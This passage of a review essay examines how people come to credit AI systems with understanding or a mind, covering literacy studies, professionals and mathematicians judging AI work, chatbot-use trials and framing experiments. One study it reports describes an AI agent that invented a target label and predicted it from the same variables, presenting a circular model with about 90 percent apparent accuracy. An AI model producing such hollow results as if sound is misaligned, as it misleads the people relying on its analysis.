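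This reversal is hard to square with the idea that people with low literacy simply like AI more. Nearly everyone was more reluctant to hand AI the human-trait tasks, such as writing editorials, than tasks such as checking facts, though this difference was smaller among people with low literacy. At the average literacy score, the preference for AI was 1.17 points lower for the human-trait tasks, and the gap shrank by about 0.19 points for each additional question a person missed. It would close at a score of roughly 4 out of 17, about six questions below the average, and few people scored that low.

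Careless answers might contribute to the pattern. People who click at random get low test scores and give middling preferences, which would make low scorers look keener on AI where most people prefer a human and less keen where most people prefer the AI. Tully and colleagues limited this problem by removing people who failed attention checks in five of the studies, and the result for students was still significant without the 42 percent who failed. The researchers measured literacy without trying to change it, so the results don't show what would happen if people took a course on AI.

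### Professionals judging AI in their own field

The most useful evidence on field experience would come from showing professionals and laypeople the same AI output and asking both groups how well the system understands the subject. There is little such direct evidence in medicine, law, programming or translation. Most of the relevant research measures related judgments or behavior, such as whether people follow the AI's advice, which answer they prefer or how carefully they check the output.

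Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied how far people change their own answers to match advice. They found that professionals who make forecasts regularly gave less weight than laypeople to advice from an algorithm, and that their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The professionals may have thought that the algorithm understood nothing, or they may just have trusted their own judgment more. Their lower accuracy shows that a professional's doubt about an algorithm is not automatically better founded than a layperson's confidence in it.

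Szymanski and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten psychologists to choose the better of two AI replies to questions from their own fields, and had an LLM judge the same pairs. The dietitians agreed with the LLM 68 percent of the time and the psychologists 64 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Szymanski and colleagues chose specialists because they thought an average user might miss inaccuracies, but that was a reason for the design, not a result.

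One item on the psychologists' questionnaire asked which of two replies "better demonstrates understanding of the patient's feelings". Psychologists had to choose one even if neither seemed to come from a system that understood anything. The item therefore measures how much understanding a reply seems to show, and rating the system would require a separate question.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, working with the same AI agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent invented a label from some of the variables and then used the same variables to predict it,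 so the model's apparent accuracy of about 90 percent was almost meaningless.

Participants with more data-science experience more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and checked what the agent had done. Novices more often left the important decisions to the agent and had trouble evaluating the result. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with the circular error. Someone who missed the error would have seen a fluent, finished analysis and might well have concluded that the agent understood the problem. Ma and colleagues did not ask participants whether they drew that conclusion, and they present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

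### Errors and standing

Specialists who doubt that AI understands their field may simply see mistakes that other people miss. If so, they should rate flawed work lower than laypeople do. They may also rate excellent work higher, because the same knowledge helps them recognise an unusually good answer.

Specialists may also be protecting their own standing. If a machine understands contracts, then understanding contracts no longer sets lawyers apart. Psychologists Santoro and Monin described a related tendency in people generally, which they called the "AI effect". After learning about advances in AI, people treat the attributes that still distinguish humans as more essential to being human. A specialist could similarly decide that the part of the job AI has mastered never required real understanding.

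Some observers think sceptics set their standards to exclude AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say that nobody ever doubted AI could achieve its latest feat, then name a new one that would change their minds. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, argues that critics define genuine intelligence so that a machine cannot qualify whatever it does. One sign is that they treat a machine's exposure to information as evidence against its ability, though nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books.

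The criticism is fair when someone abandons a test only because a machine has passed it, but there can be good reasons to change a test. A bar-exam score may be a poorer sign of legal understanding in a machine than in a law graduate. It also matters whether the person changing the test can say what would count as understanding and sticks to that standard. Neither Aaronson nor Gilestro counts how often specialists change their criteria or tests why they do so.

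### Mathematicians and the proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a useful case because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released 372 more results. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step.

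Mathematicians talked a great deal about understanding that autumn, but mostly about their own. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). After the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). In the question "Does S understand T?", S here is the mathematical community and T is a theorem, so these remarks are not evidence that mathematicians think AI understands nothing.

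Their complaint is partly practical, because Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper in ordinary language, as Landymore (2026) explains in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. De Toffoli and Duede add a philosophical reason in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A traditional proof lets mathematicians see for themselves why a statement is true. Formal code that no human can follow also establishes the statement, but mathematicians must trust the software. On this view, the achievement is incomplete because it has not given people insight, regardless of what Claude understands.

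When mathematicians did discuss what AI can do, many rated it very highly. In a declaration that appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medallists criticise AI companies but grant that LLMs can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) writes that AI has overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. Someone who equates understanding with ability could treat these judgments of ability as attributions of understanding, but they do not commit Yates or the medallists to that view.

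Irony can also distort a count of public statements. Aaronson titled a post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) to mock the use of "stochastic parrots" as a dismissive name for LLMs. Readers on social media took the title literally and scolded him for belittling the models. A researcher who sorted posts by their wording could make the same mistake and count an admirer of AI as a sceptic.

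Error detection cannot explain much of the reluctance over the verified proofs, because Lean has ruled out faulty steps, but it matters more in everyday research. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using LLMs heavily and finding that they still need considerable supervision. When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. Agreement among the models does not establish that the argument is correct, since their errors are not independent.

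Mathematicians found other faults in the verified work. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University objected that the Navier–Stokes paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. Someone who thinks understanding a proof includes knowing which ideas are essential could take this as evidence that the AI lacks understanding. It is weak evidence, because the system might represent the key ideas and still write badly, as many mathematicians do. Gómez-Serrano himself said only that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands.

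There is some evidence that professional standing also affects these judgments. András Juhász of Oxford writes in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians, Juhász included, fear for their jobs, and that recent statements often conflate this fear with the purpose of mathematical research. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) calls the essay "an existential crisis of a post". Such worries could make people more eager to say that only humans understand mathematics.

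Two facts count against explaining all of these judgments as mathematicians defending their own standing. First, mathematicians emphasised understanding before the AI proofs appeared. In April 2026, months before the proofs, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quoted the view of Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Second, someone with a great deal at stake still gave the AI credit. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward for many years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz called the paper "horribly written" and many of its citations irrelevant, but also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Someone only defending their own standing would have had little reason to point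 out that the central idea was new. Recognising this also took field experience, since a lay reader could not have told the idea from a routine construction.

These statements all come from people who chose to write or whom journalists chose to quote. Several also had a stake in the outcome, since Alpöge works for Anthropic and some of the critics were in dispute with OpenAI. The statements show which reasons mathematicians give, but not how common each reason is or whether it actually led to their judgment.

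### A design that would separate the explanations

A simple model shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose that a person's rating *R* of how well an AI understands some subject depends on the quality *Q* of its work:

*R* = *a* + *bQ*

If specialists are better at telling good work from bad, their ratings should fall further than laypeople's for flawed work and rise further for excellent work (a larger *b*). If they are defending their standing, their ratings should be lower than laypeople's at every level of quality (a smaller *a*). A study that includes only flawed work can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that specialists will be harsher.

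Translation would be a good field for the experiment, because many bilingual people have never translated for a living. Professional translators and bilingual laypeople would each rate several AI translations that an independent panel had already graded as poor, sound or excellent. They would mark any errors they found and answer a question about only one thing, such as "How well does this system understand the original text?" Before starting, a random half of each group would read an accurate article about translators losing work to AI, and the other half would read an unrelated article of the same length.

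| Comparison | If specialists detect more errors | If specialists defend their standing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor translations | Translators give lower ratings than laypeople | Translators give lower ratings than laypeople |
| Excellent translations | Translators give equal or higher ratings | Translators give lower ratings |
| After the article on lost work | Translators' ratings stay the same | Translators' ratings fall, though they find no more errors |

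Both explanations could be partly right, in which case translators would have a larger *b* and a smaller *a*. The article could also raise ratings in both groups by suggesting that AI must be good if it is replacing people. The laypeople's ratings would show the size of this effect.

The main practical difficulty would be the sample size. If each person rated only one translation, testing whether the article lowered translators' ratings more than laypeople's would require about 350 people in each of four groups, including some 700 professional translators. That would give the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two effects. Having each person rate several translations would reduce the number of people needed considerably.

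The same experiment could test whether specialists change their criteria. Participants would write down what an AI translation would have to get right to convince them that the system understood the text. Weeks later, the researchers would show each participant a translation that the panel judged to meet that participant's standard, and ask again. Everyone should also take an AI literacy test, because knowing how LLMs work might by itself change how translators rate them.

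## Whether using AI makes people credit it with a mind

In 2023, Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious. There are three possible explanations for this link. Using a chatbot may make people see a mind in it. People who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more, because they enjoy its company or trust its answers. Or a trait such as loneliness or a general readiness to anthropomorphise could lead people both to use chatbots and to see minds in them.

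These explanations could all be partly true, but they make different predictions. If use changes belief, people randomly assigned to use a chatbot should end up attributing more of a mind to it than people assigned to do something else. If belief drives use, the assignment should not change ratings, but people who gave high ratings at the start should use chatbots more once they are free to choose. If a shared trait drives both, the assignment should again make no difference, and the correlation between use and belief should shrink among people who are equally lonely or equally prone to anthropomorphise.

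A survey can't separate them, because its respondents chose how much to use AI. Statisticians call this the selection problem. Let *Y*₁ be the rating a person would give after heavy use and *Y*₀ the rating the same person would give after light use. The gap that a survey finds is then a sum of two parts:

mean *Y*₁ of heavy users − mean *Y*₀ of light users = (mean *Y*₁ − mean *Y*₀, both for heavy users) + (mean *Y*₀ of heavy users − mean *Y*₀ of light users)

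The first bracket is the effect of use on heavy users, and the second is the difference that would exist anyway. Suppose heavy users give an average rating of 32 and light users 22. If the heavy users would have averaged 29 without the extra use, then use added only 3 of the 10 points. Nobody can observe the 29, but random assignment avoids this problem by making the second bracket zero on average.

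### What a few answers do

Psychologists Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone reported an early experiment in their preprint *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023). People attributed more mind to ChatGPT after a short exposure to it, and the increase depended on how readily they anthropomorphise in general. The three later published experiments on exposure and individual differences in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026). Pazhoohi describes four experiments, with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a column carried by the website QOSHE.

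Participants rated the chatbots' agency and experience. Some read short examples of a chatbot's answers, and others talked to it themselves. Even a brief demonstration raised ratings of agency and, in some cases, experience. The column gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so any claim about size should rely on the journal article.

Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than a live conversation did. Pazhoohi explains that many participants who talked to the chatbot asked it plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, while the prepared examples displayed humour and creativity. If so, a demonstration overstates the effect of ordinary use on the ratings, at least for people who mostly look things up.

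People with more prior exposure to chatbots also gave higher ratings overall, as did people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise. Although this was an experiment, the finding about prior exposure has the same weakness as the 2023 survey, because the researchers controlled only what participants saw during it, not their earlier exposure to chatbots.

There is some evidence that loneliness is a shared cause of AI use and perceived consciousness. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a doctoral thesis covering eleven experiments, Jacobs (2025) found that lonelier people attributed more experience to LLMs but not more agency, and that this link depended on prior exposure. Perceived consciousness correlates mainly with perceived experience, so loneliness could contribute to a correlation between use and perceived consciousness without producing one between use and perceived intelligence.

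Exposure to AI may also change what people think a mind is. In another part of the thesis, people who had seen LLMs at work rated their own agency and experience higher than before, but were less inclined to think these capacities belong only to humans. People who no longer see planning, for example, as uniquely human have one less reason to deny that a machine can do it.

### Three or four weeks with a chatbot

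Three randomised trials from 2025 lasted weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied how people communicated with ChatGPT and what they discussed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using the companion app Replika with playing word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how warm and personal a chatbot's replies were.

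| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who entered | 2,539 | 183 | 2,028 |
| People who finished | 981 (39%) | 155 (85%) | 1,820 (90%) |
| Required use | 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks |
| Assigned at random | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of topic | Replika or word games | Warmth of the chatbot; emotional or political topics; memory of past chats or none |
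| Ratings related to mind | Whether the chatbot recognises or shares the user's emotions, at the end | 22 items on experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness, on days 7, 14 and 21 | Feeling understood, weekly; AI consciousness, at the end |

None of these trials compares ratings of a chatbot's mind from before the first session with later ratings, so they cannot show directly whether a month of use leads people to credit a chatbot with more of a mind. Each does provide some evidence about the explanations.

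Fang and colleagues provide the least evidence on this question, because they mainly wanted to measure loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it. Participants also decided how long to continue beyond the required five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who spent longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The trial randomised the type of chatbot but not the time spent using it, so this result may reflect who chose to use it more rather than an effect of heavy use. The same would apply to any link in these data between time spent and crediting the chatbot with a mind.

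About 61 percent of the people who enrolled are missing from the final sample, either because they left or because the researchers excluded them for missing three days in a row or averaging fewer than ten messages a session. People who find a chatbot dull or silly are probably the most likely to drop out, which would leave a sample that is unusually fond of chatbots. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, dropout was low and did not differ between conditions. In the Replika trial, 12 of 90 people dropped out of the chatbot group and 16 of 93 dropped out of the other group.

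#### Replika and the wish for company

Guingrich and Graziano included a group that did not use a chatbot, but that group rated word games instead of Replika. Some participants attributed a degree of mind even to the games. Comparing the groups would show whether people attribute more mind to Replika than to word games, not whether using Replika makes people attribute more mind to it. The comparison would have answered the second question if both groups had rated Replika.

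The trial is more informative about why some users credit the AI with more of a mind than others do. People in the Replika group used it 6.6 days a week on average, with little variation, so differences in how many days they used it are unlikely to explain much. Their ratings were predicted by how strongly they had wanted company, support or someone to talk to on day 1, before they knew their daily task. The correlation was .40, though with only 78 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .6. In the word-game group it was .07.

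Loneliness itself did not predict attribution (a correlation of .03). That seems to contradict Jacobs's thesis, but the Replika trial combined experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness in one score, which could hide a link between loneliness and attributing experience alone. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that lonely people don't always want company, because some chronically lonely people distrust others and stop seeking contact.

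Prior beliefs predicted ratings too. In a statistical model designed to avoid fitting noise, six measures taken on day 1 accounted for 35 percent of the variation in attribution, including the wish for company, general attitudes to AI, and beliefs about its agency and consciousness. People who came to Replika expecting AI to have some kind of mind tended to credit it with one. A good part of the difference between users therefore existed before their first conversation.

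However, people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company than people playing word games after one week and again after two. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale and had disappeared by day 21. Using AI may therefore temporarily strengthen a trait that encourages people to credit it with a mind.

Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the Replika group who answered a follow-up said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. If believing that Replika has a mind leads people to use it, those 14 should have rated its mind higher during the trial than the 51 who stopped. Anyone can check this in the trial's public data, but with only 14 continuing users, the comparison would detect only a large difference.

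#### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

Kirk and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings researchers can alter. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards friendlier and more humanlike replies, and added it while the model was writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer of the model, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is its strength. Each participant was randomly assigned a *λ* of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for the whole month. With positive values, the chatbot joked, simulated emotion and mentioned experiences as though it had lived them. With negative values, it was cold and formal. Tests beforehand showed that users could hardly change the chatbot's manner by asking, so participants kept the manner they were assigned. Users could easily change it when the researchers set it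 with written instructions instead.

After four weeks, participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions. On a scale from 0 to 100, users of the warmer versions gave ratings 11 points higher than users of the colder ones. The gap was 5 points on five questions about whether AI assistants really are conscious, self-aware or able to feel, and most participants still thought that AI assistants are not. The smaller gap better measures belief, because a chatbot can seem conscious to someone who is sure it isn't.

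Both groups had used AI for the same length of time, so the 5-point difference measures the effect of warm chatbots compared with cold ones. Compared with a month without any chatbot, the warm version may have raised belief in AI consciousness, the cold version may have lowered it, or both. There is no way to tell without ratings from before the trial.

Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel study in which 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session. The gap between the warm and cold versions was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that only repeated interaction changes what people believe about AI in general. But the single-session participants answered these questions about a month later, while the others answered at the end of their last week of daily conversations. A single session might have had an effect that faded before participants were asked.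 That would also fit the experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, where ratings rose after brief exposure.

One rating in this trial concerned understanding, but only of the user. Each week, participants rated how connected they felt to the AI, how far they felt it knew what they were thinking or feeling, and how far they felt it "really understands me". The warmer versions scored about 10 points higher. Across all versions, however, scores fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, or about 5 points between the first week and the fourth, and they fell faster for warmer chatbots. Participants' sadness at finishing each week's conversations rose over the same period, so they were not simply rating everything lower as they tired of the survey. Familiarity seems to have made people feel less understood, even though some of them grew more attached.

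### Why short and long exposure may differ

People are most impressed by an AI system when they first see it demonstrated. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. With time, people also see a chatbot repeat itself and make mistakes, and those who made excuses for its odd replies, as Weizenbaum described, may run out of them. If people attribute minds partly to make sense of unfamiliar behaviour, they should have less need to as the behaviour becomes familiar.

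Other processes take time, because a user has to return before a chatbot can seem to remember anything or a relationship can develop. Guingrich and Graziano review a twelve-week study by Skjuve and colleagues of 28 new Replika users, whose relationships with the app formed gradually, much as human relationships do. In another study they review, by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. They liked it less over time and did not come to see it as a friend. Repeated conversations can therefore bring users closer to a chatbot or make them like it less, and a result from one system may not apply to another.

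Even the long trials involved little chatbot use by the standards of heavy users. Five minutes a day for 28 days comes to 2 hours and 20 minutes, and some people spend that long with a chatbot in a day. The trials are therefore not a safe basis for predicting the effects of years of daily use.

Chatbots and companion apps may also have different effects, because chatbots mostly answer questions while companion apps act as a friend. In Colombatto and colleagues' 2024 follow-up, use of companion apps predicted higher ratings of ChatGPT's mind, but use of chatbots did not. Selection could explain this difference, since people who install Replika probably already want company, and the Replika trial found more attribution of mind among such people.

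Kirk and colleagues provide evidence that using AI can itself make people see it as more conscious, apart from any effect of who chooses to use it. They randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy with the same chatbots, and randomly varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People who discussed personal matters later rated AI assistants 5.4 points higher for how conscious they seem than those who discussed policy. Memory raised the rating by 4.5 points. Personal conversation and memory are both typical of companion apps.

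Sorting people by the product they use, though, is a mistake. A third of the UK adults who entered that trial had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT. Only 5 percent had used an app built for companionship. Classifying survey respondents by product therefore groups many who treat ChatGPT as a companion with people who use it to fix spreadsheets.

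### More users without more believers

In the United States, belief in sentient AI stayed flat in the AIMS survey from 2021 to 2026, while weekly use of LLMs rose from almost nothing to 65 percent. If using AI made people much more likely to see a mind in it, belief should have risen too.

These figures put a rough limit on the effect. Suppose that becoming a weekly user makes a person *d* percentage points more likely to say yes. The share saying yes should then have risen by about 0.65*d*. Allowing for sampling error, the survey is consistent with a rise of at most about 2 points, so:

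*d* ≤ 2/0.65 ≈ 3 percentage points

The effect could be larger only if something else, such as growing hostility to AI, pushed belief down at the same time.

The experiments are consistent with this limit, partly because they measure average ratings rather than the share of people who believe AI is sentient. If a person's rating goes from 10 to 15 on a scale of 100, the average rises, but that person will still answer no when asked whether AI is sentient. Many such shifts could leave the share of believers unchanged. The 5-point difference also came from comparing warm chatbots with cold ones, and the chatbots most people use every day fall somewhere between the two.

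Selection alone could produce the whole pattern. If people who already saw minds in machines were the first to take up chatbots, surveys would find that users attribute more of a mind to AI than non-users do, while the total number of believers stayed flat. In that case, the average rating among users should fall as doubters start using AI too. Researchers could test this by asking about both use and belief in every wave of a repeated survey and plotting users' ratings separately.

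### The minimum design

To show that using a chatbot makes people attribute a mind to it, researchers need to assign use at random and measure attribution before and after. Everyone first rates the same named chatbot. Half then use it daily for some weeks while the other half do something equally regular, such as word games. Then both groups rate the chatbot again. The effect of use is the difference between the two changes:

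effect = (after − before, chatbot group) − (after − before, comparison group)

The comparison group controls for anything that affects everyone, such as a news story about AI or answering the same questions twice. Researchers should try to get final ratings even from people who stop using the chatbot, and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Another rating a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

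Such a trial need not be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* points, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²(1 − *r*²)/*δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second rating. With *δ* = 5, *σ* = 25 and *r* = .6, this gives 251 people in each group, or about 295 to allow for 15 percent dropping out. (The values of *σ* and *r* are guesses, and a pilot study could replace them.) The whole trial would be about three times the size of the Replika study and less than a third the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues.

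A harder problem is that few people are new to chatbots any more, and a comparison group would keep using them outside the study. Researchers can instead randomly assign some people an encouragement, such as a payment for using a chatbot every day, then divide the difference in ratings between the groups by the difference in use. If the payment added 20 minutes a day and ratings rose by 2 points, each extra 10 minutes a day would raise ratings by about 1 point. This works only if the payment affects ratings solely by increasing use, so the comparison group should get the same money for some other task. A trial could also pay heavy users to stop for a month. If use keeps their ratings high, the ratings should drop.

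Researchers should ask about understanding separately from consciousness, because over a month of conversations people can come to feel less understood by a chatbot while growing more attached to it.

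## Which features and descriptions of AI raise attribution

Kirk and colleagues changed people's ratings of AI consciousness by varying a chatbot's warmth. Other experimenters have used the same method, keeping the system and the mix of participants constant while varying what the chatbot writes, whether it speaks, who supposedly wrote a reply, or what participants hear about LLMs beforehand.

Some experimenters show each person every version of an AI or its description. Differences between people then cancel out, but participants may guess what the experiment is about. Others show each person one version at random, which hides the comparison but requires more people. Either way, it is hard to change only one thing. A chatbot instructed to be warm may also write longer replies and ask more questions, in which case the measured effect of warmth will include the effects of those changes.

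### Machines, tools or companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* is the most direct test of how descriptions affect attribution. In November 2024, 470 US adults who knew little about AI watched one of three videos about LLMs, or no video, and then rated LLMs on 40 capacities from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The videos were loosely based on Dennett's three stances, lasted under five minutes each, and shared a narrator and much of their script. One presented LLMs as machines and explained next-word prediction. Another presented them as tools, with example uses and tips for writing requests. The third presented them as companions, and its narrator compared talking to an LLM to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

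Only the companion video changed the ratings.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological, such as getting hungry | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Average of the three rows | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |

The published confidence intervals imply that the overall difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who saw the companion video and one who did not, the first would give the higher average rating about 62% of the time. That is a sizeable effect for a five-minute video, but it did not persuade people that LLMs feel, since the average emotional rating rose only from very low to low.

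*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier conference paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues, reported larger numbers for the same experiment, with overall averages of 3.37 for the companion group, 2.90 for the tool group, 2.80 for the machine group and 2.89 for the group that saw no video. Both papers use the same answers but group the 40 capacities differently. The earlier paper used Weisman and colleagues' categories of body, heart and mind, while the later one used three groups derived from the new ratings. Both give each group equal weight however many capacities it contains, so moving capacities between groups changes the overall average.

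Some participants may have repeated what they had heard. The companion script uses "understand" or "understanding" seven times and calls LLMs "social and intelligent beings". The survey then asked people to answer from prior experience and "what you just learned in the video". The researchers counted five of the 40 capacities as mentioned in the video, including "understanding how others are feeling". Average ratings of those five were 0.99 points higher after the companion video than with no video. Ratings of the other 35 were also higher, by 0.39 points, so viewers drew some conclusions of their own.

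The machine and tool videos also showed the LLM as a labelled box, while the companion video showed it as a robot. The experiment therefore tests each presentation as a whole and cannot isolate how much the words contributed.

### Beliefs changed, but reliance mostly did not

The researchers repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new people and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised ratings, by about as much as before. Cognitive ratings were lower overall than nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), which might mean that people had become less impressed with LLMs. The drop might also be due to recruitment, since the researchers screened the new sample for infrequent use of LLMs and the earlier one for limited knowledge of AI.

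This time participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, for example whether the human brain is smaller or bigger than it was 100,000 years ago. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. In one contradictory answer, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica had completely banned diving there, and then recommended licensed diving tours.

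Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85 percent of the time when its reply was consistent and 62 percent when it was not. The video they had seen did not affect overall agreement, which was between 74 and 77 percent in all four groups. But people who had seen the machine video were more sensitive to contradictions, agreeing with 87 percent of consistent replies and only 57 percent of contradictory ones. The other groups agreed with about 64 percent of contradictory replies, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

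The machine video made people more cautious without changing what they thought an LLM's mind was like, while the companion video changed their view of its mind without making them more cautious. Caution would not necessarily have improved participants' scores on this quiz, because contradictory replies were as likely as consistent ones to contain the right answer. Participants were right about 45 percent of the time with either kind. Contradictions are probably a better warning sign outside the quiz. The machine video result is also a single finding (*p* = .004) that needs to be replicated.

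The companion video's lack of effect on reliance is less surprising given how weakly ratings of LLMs' cognitive capacities predicted agreement with Theta. People who rated those capacities one point higher had about 18 percent higher odds of agreeing, which corresponds to about 78 percent agreement rather than 75 percent. If the link is causal, a video that raises cognitive ratings by half a point should raise agreement by about 1.5 percentage points, and the experiment was far too small to detect that. Emotional ratings did not predict agreement.

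Some participants rated LLMs after the quiz instead of before it. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who did the quiz first gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 against 5.83), and the researchers conclude that using Theta weakened the video's message. However, the difference was at least as large among people who had seen the tool video (4.79 against 5.33), so the gap between the two groups did not shrink. A simpler reading is that using a contradictory chatbot lowered people's opinion of LLMs whichever of these two videos they had seen.

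### Why explaining the mechanism changed so little

People who saw the machine video gave almost the same ratings as people who saw no video. The conference paper reports a drop of 0.09 points, with a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, so a small drop is possible, but not one as large as the rise from the companion video. This result goes against a common expectation that explaining next-word prediction will stop people from seeing a mind in a chatbot. Weizenbaum hoped for something similar with ELIZA.

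One reason may be that people already thought of LLMs as machines. Without a video, they gave LLMs emotional ratings near the bottom of the scale, so there was little for an explanation to correct. This cannot be the only reason, because cognitive ratings were near the middle and could easily have fallen.

Those cognitive ratings may have stayed the same because viewers can accept that an LLM predicts words and still think it reasons in order to predict them well. The explanation may also have raised some people's ratings and lowered others', leaving the average unchanged.

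The machine video also described the mechanism in mental terms. Its narrator says that LLMs "pay attention" to clues in a text, asks viewers how they would finish a sentence about a favourite summer activity, and adds that attention in an LLM "works similarly". "Paying attention" was also one of the 40 capacities. Encouraging viewers to understand the machine by comparing it with themselves may have cancelled out any doubt the technical account produced. A version of the video that described the same steps as arithmetic would test this.

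### Self-reflection, emotion and knowledge

Descriptions tell people about AI in general, but most users judge a chatbot by its replies. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, and 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious the AI seemed in it. For each person *i*, the team fitted an equation predicting the rating of passage *j*:

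rating*ᵢⱼ* = *aᵢ* + *b*₁*ᵢx*₁*ⱼ* + … + *b*₈*ᵢx*₈*ⱼ*

Each *x* is the passage's score on one feature. The matching *b* is how much that person's rating changes when the score rises by one point and the other seven scores stay the same. The equation predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. The rest may have used other cues, given every passage a similar rating or answered carelessly.

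An AI's self-reflection, such as insight into its own inner states, raised perceived consciousness for 39 of the 82 people, and expressing its own emotions did so for 35. Displaying knowledge lowered perceived consciousness for 39. Empathy with the user made little difference, so people seem to have distinguished between an AI that recognises feelings and one that claims to have them.

The same feature could also raise attribution in some people and lower it in others. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 participants into seven groups by which features influenced them. Fluent, witty language made an AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. Perhaps some people associate polished prose with a person, while others think the machine is trying to please them. An experiment that reported only the average effect of fluency might find none, because the opposite effects could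 cancel out. To detect such differences, researchers need many ratings from each person, as in this study.

It is less certain that there are seven distinct groups, since a clustering method will sort people into groups even if they differ only by degree. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, checked the grouping by removing one person at a time and assigning that person again, and 79 of the 82 returned to their original group. The sorting rule is therefore stable within this sample, but a new sample might produce different groups.

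Kang and Kim also gave the passages to nine LLMs, 30 times each. In 268 of the 270 runs, the pattern of ratings was closest to that of the people who gave self-reflection the most weight. Some researchers use LLMs in place of survey respondents, and here they would have missed the other ways people judged consciousness.

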